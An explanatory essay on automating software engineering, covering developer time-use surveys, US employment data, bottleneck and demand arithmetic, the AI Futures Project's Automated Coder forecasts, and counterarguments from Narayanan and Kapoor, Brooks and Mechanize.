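# The automation of software engineering and when AI might replace human programmers

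## What programmers do and what replacing them could mean

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a computer program should do, then designing, writing, testing, releasing and maintaining it. Since 2021, AI systems have taken over a growing share of coding, the part of this work that involves writing and changing the program's text. AI researchers, economists and programmers disagree about whether and when AI will take over the rest, with forecasts ranging from a few years to no foreseeable date. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different events. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to write nearly all code next year and an economist who expects programmers to keep their jobs for decades could both be right.

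### One feature, from request to running system

Suppose a chain of dental clinics asks the company that supplies its booking software to let patients move appointments by text message.

An engineer, often with a product manager, first asks the customer what the clinics want, including whether a patient may cancel an hour beforehand and what should happen when a mother and two children share a phone number. Sometimes they conclude that the feature is not worth building. Otherwise, the engineer designs it, deciding which parts of the existing system it will touch and what it will do when two patients ask for the same slot in the same second. Engineers write code only after this, and they spend much of that stage reading the code that is already there.

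The finished code is checked before it goes to the clinics. In a large company, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), colleagues usually review the proposed change, automated tests check that it works with existing systems, a scan looks for security holes, and someone approves the release. Such companies also control which employees may alter live systems, and they log every change. Engineers maintain the code after release. For example, when the text-message provider changes its rules, or every reminder goes out an hour late because the clocks went back in October, an engineer has to find out what went wrong. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, lists analysing users' needs, maintenance and documentation among a developer's ordinary duties.

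### Where the hours go

Coding takes up a fairly small part of the week. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the previous five working days. Coding new features took about 11 per cent of their time, slightly less than meetings and other communication at 12. Debugging took 9, design 6 and code review 5, and the rest went on work such as security, support tickets and documentation. The 11 per cent excludes restructuring old code and writing tests, which the survey counted separately. Only 8 per cent of invited developers answered, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

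Other surveys give somewhat higher figures. Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, collected 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers, who spent 17 per cent of a typical day coding, 15 per cent in meetings and 5 per cent on review. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) compares those shares with its own pandemic sample, in which coding took 18 to 20 per cent. Danshyna (2025), in *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding*, reported a survey by the market-research firm IDC that gave 16 per cent for 2024. The essay *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate of 25 to 35 per cent from the consulting firm Bain, but that figure combines writing and testing, and is a share of the whole development cycle, not of one person's week.

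The share of time spent on code review is less certain. It was 5 per cent in both Microsoft surveys, but *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2013 study by Bosu and Carver for a figure of 6.4 hours a week, or 16 per cent of a forty-hour week.

A second group of studies measures how much time developers spend understanding code. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reports that Xia and colleagues followed 78 professionals over 3,148 working hours and found that this took about 58 per cent of their time. JetBrains Research (2026), the research arm of a company that makes programming tools, cites a study of activity logs that found developers spent 70 per cent of their time reading, navigating and reviewing. These figures are compatible with the surveys because the categories overlap. If an engineer reads code for forty minutes to fix a bug, that time counts as debugging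 in one study and as comprehension in the other. The choice of measure matters for forecasting, because an AI that only types can take over perhaps a fifth of the week, while one that also understands the code it works on could take over more than half.

Most of these figures predate the current tools. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and in the second survey 82 per cent reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks on which developers did not, on average, report spending less time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code AI agents produce, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

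All of this rests on what developers say about themselves, which is weak evidence of what they do. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5 per cent of respondents said AI had cut their coding time. Yet logs from their editors showed that AI users typed more over time, with a monthly rise of 587 characters, compared with 75 for developers who did not use AI. Typing more does not necessarily mean spending more hours coding, but one would not expect it from people who are giving up coding.

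### From autocomplete to teams of agents

AI coding tools have changed substantially several times in five years. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next line or function as the developer typed, and the developer accepted or rejected it. By 2023, developers could also use chat to ask questions about their code in plain language, or paste in an error message and get an explanation. Autocomplete and chat are both coding assistants, because a person still writes the program.

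A coding agent carries out a task by itself over many steps. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent reads the project's files, plans changes across several of them, runs commands and tests, examines any failures, revises, and delivers a finished change. The start-up Cognition demonstrated an early commercial agent, Devin, in March 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025. By 2026 all the major products could run several agents in parallel on larger tasks. In the arrangement Bhati sketches, a coordinating agent hands out the work, some agents write code, others write tests or watch the running system, and people state the goal, review the result and approve the release.

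Some developers kept using older tools after newer ones arrived. In January 2026, JetBrains Research (2026) found that 28 per cent of developers still used the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot for programming work.

### Five events that forecasts confuse

"AI replaces programmers" can refer to at least five different things.

1. AI writes most lines of code. This is the easiest to count and the least informative. Agents tend to produce more code than a person would, because producing it costs them so little, so the AI share can rise without any matching fall in human work.
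2. AI completes most of the tasks that people assign to it. Here someone has already decided what needs doing and can tell when it is done. Researchers track progress with the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent.
3. A leading AI company reaches the Automated Coder. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the point at which such a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition compares two losses. It does not require that the engineers have become useless, and it concerns only a company with the best models and staff who know how to use them.
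4. AI does everything an engineer does at a computer. In the dental example that takes in the video calls with the clinics, the advice not to build the feature, and the hunt for the October clock fault, with nobody checking.
5. Employment of programmers falls sharply.

JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they said agents wrote about 47 per cent of their code outright. Only 22 per cent put that share above 80 per cent. Senior developers delegated more of their code to agents than juniors did, and about a third of developers in China, Japan and South Korea put the share above 80 per cent, against 16 per cent in Europe. The average counts every developer equally, but heavy users of agents probably produce more code than others, so agents may already write more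 than half of all new lines.

At some companies, the share of code written by AI passed half long ago. Boris Cherny of Anthropic has said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code is AI-generated, according to the trade publication LeadDev. LeadDev noted that Anthropic sells coding tools and so has an interest in the claim. The same article quotes Gustav Söderström, co-chief executive of the streaming service Spotify, as saying in February 2026 that its top developers "have not written a single line of code since December." AI had written all of those developers' code, but Spotify still employed them as developers.

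These events don't have to happen in the order listed. Employment could drop well before AI can do the whole job, if five engineers with agents can produce as much software as ten used to and customers don't want more. It could also stay high for years after AI can do the whole job, because companies are slow to reorganise. And employment can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Raymond and Dillon found that hiring slowed between 2022 and 2024 even at firms that never bought Copilot.

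### How many programmers there are

Whether employment has fallen depends on who counts as a programmer. US statistics separate software developers from computer programmers, though everyday speech does not. Officially, software developers work out what users need, then design and maintain the program, and many also write the code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* defines programmers as people who turn developers' designs into instructions a computer can follow, and who test and correct the result. The job counts below come from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), an employer survey that excludes the self-employed. The projections are also the Bureau's, as republished in WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026).

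| US category | Jobs, May 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | +10.2% |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | −7.3% |
| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | 186,740 | +5.7% |

There are about eighteen software developers for every computer programmer, so headlines about the collapse of "computer programmers" concern a small and unusual part of the field. The Bureau names automation as a cause of the decline, but it also expects software developers to take over some of the more skilled programming work, so part of the decline is a change in job title.

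The number of programmers is also uncertain. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series from the government's household survey, shows 352,000 full-time computer programmers in 2025, nearly four times the employers' figure. The most likely reason is that households describe jobs in their own words, and many people whom employers would classify as software developers call themselves programmers. The household figure rose by 8 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

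The official numbers have two limits as evidence against a forecast of rapid change. The employer survey pools answers collected over three years, from November 2022 to May 2025, so a sudden shift in the mix of occupations will show up late. The projections also assume that technology will advance about as it has in the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* states this assumption, adds that the Bureau adjusts for new technology only on convincing evidence, and describes the uncertainty about AI as "very high". The projected 10 per cent growth in developers is therefore poor evidence that AI will not replace them, because the method largely assumes that it won't.

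### Tasks, jobs and the demand for software

Economists distinguish a task, such as writing a test, from a job, which is a set of tasks done by one person. AI automates tasks, and its effect on a job depends on which tasks remain and how much of the product people want to buy.

A technology substitutes for a worker if employers want less of that worker's labour as the technology improves, and complements the worker if they want more. The same tool can substitute for some workers but not for others. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer juniors for code-heavy roles but as many experienced engineers as before.

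A bottleneck task is one that AI has not sped up and that therefore limits how much the whole process can speed up. The arithmetic is short. Let *s* be the share of working time that AI affects and *u* the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds that share up. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*u*).

If AI makes coding ten times faster and coding is 16 per cent of the week, the engineer becomes about 1.17 times as fast overall. Infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 1.19. The same tenfold speedup applied to the 58 per cent of time spent understanding code would make the engineer 2.1 times as fast. This calculation assumes the other tasks take as long as before, so it overstates the gain if review takes longer when machines write the code, and understates it if agents start to take over review as well.

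The last term, the price elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for a piece of software by 20 per cent and the price falls by the same percentage. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 12 per cent more software, and the industry needs 11 per cent fewer hours of work. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 40 per cent more, and the industry needs 12 per cent more hours. Total hours rise only if the elasticity is above 1. The dental clinics' elasticity depends on how many features they have turned down because the quote was too high, and how many of those they would order at four-fifths of the price.

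## The case that AI will take over software engineering within a few years

The people who expect AI to take over software engineering soonest mostly build AI systems or forecast their progress for a living. They point to how quickly coding tools have improved. In five years, the tools went from completing a line of code to completing tasks that would take a developer a day. The pace seems to be rising, and the companies that make the tools now use them to build better ones. These predictions differ by several years, and they don't all refer to the same event.

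### What the executives predicted, and what happened

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That forecast covered only writing code, which is one part of a software engineer's job. In January 2026 he went further and predicted that AI could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months.

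In February 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reported predictions that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, had made on a podcast. He expected the title of software engineer to "start to go away" by the end of the year, with "builder" replacing it, and he expected many other companies to have Claude write all their code by then. The title could vanish while the number of jobs stayed the same, because a builder who talks to users, decides what to make and directs agents does much of what the engineer in the dental example does.

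Amodei's March 2025 forecast failed for the industry as a whole. It was supposed to come true by September 2025, but developers surveyed by JetBrains in mid-2026 still estimated that agents wrote 47 per cent of their code on average. If Cherny is right, the forecast came true a little late inside Anthropic. He said he had not edited a line by hand since November 2025, and he has estimated that AI writes close to 100 per cent of the whole company's code.

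The January 2026 forecast has about a month left and will almost certainly be wrong. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November about its own agents. Working without human help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). OpenAI described people as "still central" to AI development. If agents at one of the best-equipped AI companies fail this often on hard engineering tasks, AI is not yet doing most of what software engineers do. Anthropic's agents may be further along, but Anthropic has published less about how often they fail.

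Cherny's forecasts are harder to prove wrong. "Start to go away" is vague, and "many" companies could mean almost any number. In the same interview he said he still checked Claude's code, because he didn't think anyone could yet be "totally hands-off".

OpenAI has a better record with a dated target, partly because it chose a modest one. In autumn 2025 it aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it succeeded, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Judging by the November figures, the intern still needs help with more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

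Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate the forecast precisely enough that it could be proven wrong. It considers the forecast unlikely to come true but gives the company some credit for making one. That seems fair. Executives who sell coding tools have an interest in early dates, and they judge AI progress from inside the companies where those tools work best.

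### Why the rest of the job might follow

Forecasters outside the big AI companies have set out the reasoning in more detail. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, and her prediction was already above the long-run trend. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours. She treated the twelve-hour estimate as uncertain, since its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but she noted that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once.

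An engineer's job is more than one long task, so AI might handle longer and longer tasks without ever being able to do the whole job. Cotra responds that long projects are mostly made up of short ones. Five people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, but a team can, and usually should, divide a month's work into parts such as a checkout page and an inventory screen. If larger projects can be divided the same way, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because a team also needs people who understand the whole project, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap to run and can keep at tedious work, so they can do far more documentation and task-tracking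 than human teams do.

The other half of the argument is that AI companies are software companies, so better coding agents help them build the next agents sooner. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecast dates on this feedback loop.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The project's central milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather give up its engineers than its coding AI. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used three methods to estimate when this will happen. Each method estimates when a quantity that rises as AI improves will reach the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder.

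The time-horizon method extrapolates METR's measurements of task length. Its weak point is that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's lead author, lowered the horizon he requires from three years of human work to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, this change brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

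The revenue method fits a curve relating a leading AI company's annual revenue to the capability of its models, then relies on a guess of how much such a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

The authors prefer the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is uplift minus 1, and the method assumes that this gain grows exponentially. It needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians for them are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19. After five months it is 2, after ten it is 4, after fifteen it is 8 and after twenty it is 16. In general the wait is

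doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)),

which here is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The same formula shows which inputs matter.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
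| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | early 2030 |

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for one unusually strong model. The starting uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR experiment with developers, and METR thought its results were biased downwards. The forecast depends most on the doubling time, which multiplies everything else, and least on the target uplift. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure from the project's full model, adds only four months.

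All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat reassuring. I find it less so, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and each method uses the same model of how fast AI capability grows. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but that Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift numbers.

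Their final forecasts also include their own judgement about what the model leaves out.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's forecast has a long tail partly because of his experience with *AI 2027*. He made his own forecast there later than his model's output to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and he now thinks the later date was the better one.

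All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no law, pause or voluntary restraint to slow it down. This was unclear until August, when the assumption was explicitly adopted. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would expect later dates.

### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that it had slipped to 2028 by publication and that other members of the team had later medians. It suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years.

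| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

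The December 2025 dates came with a rebuilt model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because its authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast earlier, chiefly because new models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons seen since 2024. It also cites Claude Code's annualized revenue, which was more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

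In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the original scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. More data raised this to 75 per cent in July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Some predictions did well, such as the forecast of $18 billion a year for OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion. The forecast for mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, was 85 per cent, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent.

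The average overstates how accurate the scenario was about replacing programmers, because uplift, the measure closest to that, lagged well behind the rest. Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, so by the end of the year uplift had only reached about the level they had assumed at the start. They also graded their own scenario, on measures they had picked. Still, the scenario was specific enough to grade, and progress ran at three-quarters of the speed it predicted, which is a much better record than most forecasts in this field have. At that speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

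The November revision was the sharpest. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

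Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The milestone covers research as well as coding, so it requires more than the Automated Coder does, and a company that reached it in 2027 would presumably have automated its coding by then. They interpreted METR's findings as showing that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 per cent.

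This miss supports shorter timelines, but it also casts doubt on the model that produces them. The authors kept the old model and selected only the simulated futures that matched METR's number, which gave a median of February 2027. Those futures had been very unlikely under the model three months earlier, and the authors admit that they could not settle why it had gone wrong. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, which I think are a better guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

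### How far to trust the employees' estimates

Nobody has directly measured how much AI speeds up work inside the AI companies. Kokotajlo's inputs rely on surveys in which Anthropic's staff said how much faster AI made them, and their average answer rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Kokotajlo and his coauthors accept that people probably exaggerate, and reply that a constant exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. That is correct, since a gain that everyone overstates threefold still doubles just as often. But the method also needs the current speedup, and exaggerating that number changes the result a great deal.

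Later evidence on the size of the speedup conflicts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that the speedup reported in informal polls at Anthropic reached 12 in October 2026. He calculates that even a speedup of 7 would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3.

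With a five-month doubling time and a threshold of 20, an uplift of 12 puts the Automated Coder four months away and an uplift of 1.3 puts it thirty months away. Both uplifts describe research work as a whole, so neither fits the coding formula exactly. The OpenAI answer also understates AI's total value, because the alternative offered was an older model rather than no AI. But OpenAI's question is the more useful kind, because the Automated Coder is defined by which loss a company would prefer. OpenAI's researchers would give up two in five colleagues, while the milestone requires a company to be willing to give up all its software engineers.

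Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more of it. In one model he cites, doubling experimental computing power relative to trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

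### Whether the curve runs all the way

Assuming exponential growth in the gain from AI means assuming that AI will eventually handle even the last few coding tasks. Let *s* be the share of coding work that AI handles, and suppose for simplicity that it does its share instantly. The bottleneck formula then gives an uplift of 1/(1 − *s*), so the gain, which is uplift minus 1, is *s*/(1 − *s*). An uplift of 2 means that AI handles half the work, and an uplift of 20 means that it handles 95 per cent. If *s* follows the S-shaped logistic curve common in the spread of new technology and levels off at 100 per cent, the gain grows exponentially, as the method assumes. If the curve levels off at 90 per cent, uplift never passes 10 and the Automated Coder never arrives. An uplift of 2 today is consistent with either curve, so it can't show which one AI is following.

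The main crux is the assumption in the project's full model that automation reaches 100 per cent at a definite date, which the simple model does not make. This makes the gain speed up towards the end. The project argues that AI will eventually do every coding task, and that it is unrealistic to suppose people will always do some of them better. That seems right in the long run, but it is much weaker support for full automation by 2028, because the remaining 5 or 10 per cent may contain the hardest work. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's authors, similarly worries that AI's judgement and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold uplift back.

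Evidence on recent trends is mixed. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark projections with the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give their agents. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he put the best models' time horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate from internal use and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' estimates were about 12 and 9 minutes.

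The gap can be consistent with agents completing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, because Naam's comparison requires 80 per cent reliability. An agent that succeeds about half the time on tasks of a few hours may reach 80 per cent only on ten-minute tasks. Naam considers the objections that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Either could shrink the gap, but the difference to be explained is more than a hundredfold. An employer who wants to do without engineers needs agents that succeed reliably, and the trend that the forecasters extrapolate is least certain at high reliability.

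### From one AI company to every employer

Even if the Automated Coder arrives on Kokotajlo's date, it will arrive at one company, which has the best models, some of them unreleased, and can spend on a scale that few others would consider. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, more than most engineers earn in a month. A firm that writes booking software for dentists will not spend that much, and it would still need someone to find out what the clinics want.

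The project expects the wider economy to change mainly because AI improves, and less because coding agents gradually spread. It argues that once AI can do AI research, it will soon build systems that outdo top human experts at virtually every mental task. The project calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI and gave it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Such AI could also do the parts of software work that aren't coding, such as the calls with the dental clinics.

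Tadepalli objects to this step. METR's findings concern AI research at an AI company, and skill in other fields may depend on data that companies can gather only slowly, by having AI do that work and seeing what goes wrong. Nothing in the METR report should change the mind of someone who already doubted that automation would spread from AI research to everything else. The forecasters hope their condition is not met, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. In the post that moved their forecasts to 2027, they also called for an industry-wide pause.

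## The case that programmers will be needed long after AI writes the code

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over coding and, soon afterwards, everything else an engineer does. Many researchers agree about coding but doubt that the rest will soon follow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that better AI will not by itself remove the need for engineers, because people will still decide what software to build and be responsible for what it does. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that makes training tasks for coding agents, argue that AI will eventually do the whole job, but not soon, because the job involves almost everything a person can do at a computer.

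Around 2050, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the company that makes the dental booking software to have engineers in charge of machines that do most of the work, while Mechanize's founders would probably expect it to have no engineers.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", whose layers are three kinds of work that an engineer may switch among several times in an afternoon.

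Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying the behaviour and planning. For example, someone must decide whether a patient may cancel by text an hour before an appointment. A clinic that loses money on every unfilled appointment wants to forbid it, a parent with a feverish child wants to be able to cancel, and the booking company wants one rule for all its customers so that it has only one version to maintain. Either rule takes only a few lines of code. Narayanan and Kapoor think this layer is hard to automate because it depends on users' needs, market signals, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation.

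Executing means design and implementation, and they think AI has already removed most of the human work from it. Delivering covers testing, integration, maintenance and answering for the result. Suppose the new feature texts a teenager's appointment details to a number she shares with her mother, who didn't know about the appointment. The clinic complains, and the booking company has to explain what happened, fix it and perhaps pay. An agent might trace the fault in a minute, but it can't be sued or dismissed. The clinic expects to speak to the person who approved the change, or to their manager.

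Narayanan and Kapoor's third bottleneck, alongside deciding and delivering, is a deep human understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings. They treat it as a precondition for the other two. Engineers must understand the system as long as they make the decisions and answer for the outcome. If people stopped doing those two things, most of the need for human understanding would disappear.

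Some evidence suggests that engineers' work is moving in this direction. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, summarises a study in which Annie Vella asked 158 professional engineers how they used AI and found that their effort had shifted from creating code to what she calls "supervisory engineering work", which means directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Developers saved only 44 per cent of the agents' code to their projects, and they asked for help understanding existing code more often than for new code. Where developers let agents work unsupervised, the saved changes introduced security holes at nine times the rate of changes written by humans alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the exact figures may not hold elsewhere because the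 developers chose to take part.

They go further and claim that even instant, perfect execution would be only a small change from today, because AI has already compressed the middle layer. That is probably true of the heaviest users but less true of the average developer, whose agents write only about half of the code. Many employers have yet to go through much of this change, so we can't yet tell from current employment what happens when the middle layer disappears.

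The June essay is the first in a series, and the second instalment is meant to explain why individual engineers may have a rough time even if overall demand stays healthy. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by the same writers, develops the general idea behind the essay, that people can absorb AI as they absorbed earlier technologies. In July, Narayanan presented the argument in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Fortune (2026) describes a slide from the talk that showed two hamburgers. In the one labelled "With AI", the patty has shrunk to a sliver and the buns have swollen. The slide makes a stronger claim than the essay, which said that AI had left the outer layers largely unchanged. Swollen buns could mean that engineers now spend more hours deciding and delivering, or only that these tasks fill more of a shorter job. These two readings have opposite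 implications for employment.

### Brooks's limit on what tools can do

A well-known early version of this argument is the 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system. Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as clumsy programming languages, and shrinks as they improve. Essential difficulty comes from the problem itself, because someone has to work out exactly what the software should do in every case. Brooks predicted that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

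The prediction is based on the same arithmetic as the bottleneck formula. Even perfect tools could bring a tenfold gain only if at least nine-tenths of the effort were accidental, and Brooks thought earlier improvements had already removed too much of the accidental effort for that to be true.

People already hoped in 1986 that AI would transform programming. In "No Silver Bullet", Brooks listed AI among the technologies that would reduce only accidental difficulty, the kind that comes from programmers' tools and methods. Narayanan and Kapoor treat his essay as a forceful account of why deciding what to build is such a large part of software work.

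Brooks's arithmetic holds for any tool that leaves the essential work to people. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, is such a tool because it can't help anyone decide whether patients may cancel at short notice. A coding agent can list the cases that nobody thought of, including the shared phone number, and propose a rule for each. Brooks showed that specifying software is hard, and it will remain hard whoever does it, but he did not show that only people can do it. His limit on productivity therefore depends on what AI can learn, which is the question Mechanize's founders try to answer.

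### Why some skills are hard to train

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) write in *How to fully automate software engineering* that by May 2025 models outperformed most engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet coding agents still needed close supervision. The models were unreliable, handled long contexts badly and had a narrow range of skills. Erdil and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to the training data. If GPT-4 had been trained on only the text available in 1980, they argue, no amount of computing power would have made up for the missing text. They think AI companies in 2025 were similarly short of material for teaching a model to be an engineer.

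They expect the solution to come in stages. Developers first train a model on records of professionals doing the job, so that it succeeds at least occasionally. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Without the first stage, the model would fail every time and reinforcement learning would have nothing to strengthen. If the practice tasks are varied and realistic enough, the model eventually learns to learn on the job from its own successes and failures, and no longer needs specially built tasks.

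The difficulty is scoring the model's attempts, because there are far too many for people to mark and the marking has to be automatic. This is easy when a thorough set of tests already exists, because the code either passes or fails. Erdil and colleagues list things that are much harder to mark, including whether an agent did what a customer without a full technical specification wanted, whether its code is maintainable, and whether it avoided "trapdoor" decisions, which are hard to reverse. In the dental example, a test can confirm that two patients never get the same slot, but not that the clinics will like the feature. Whether the code is easy to change may become clear only eighteen months later, when the text-message provider changes its rules.

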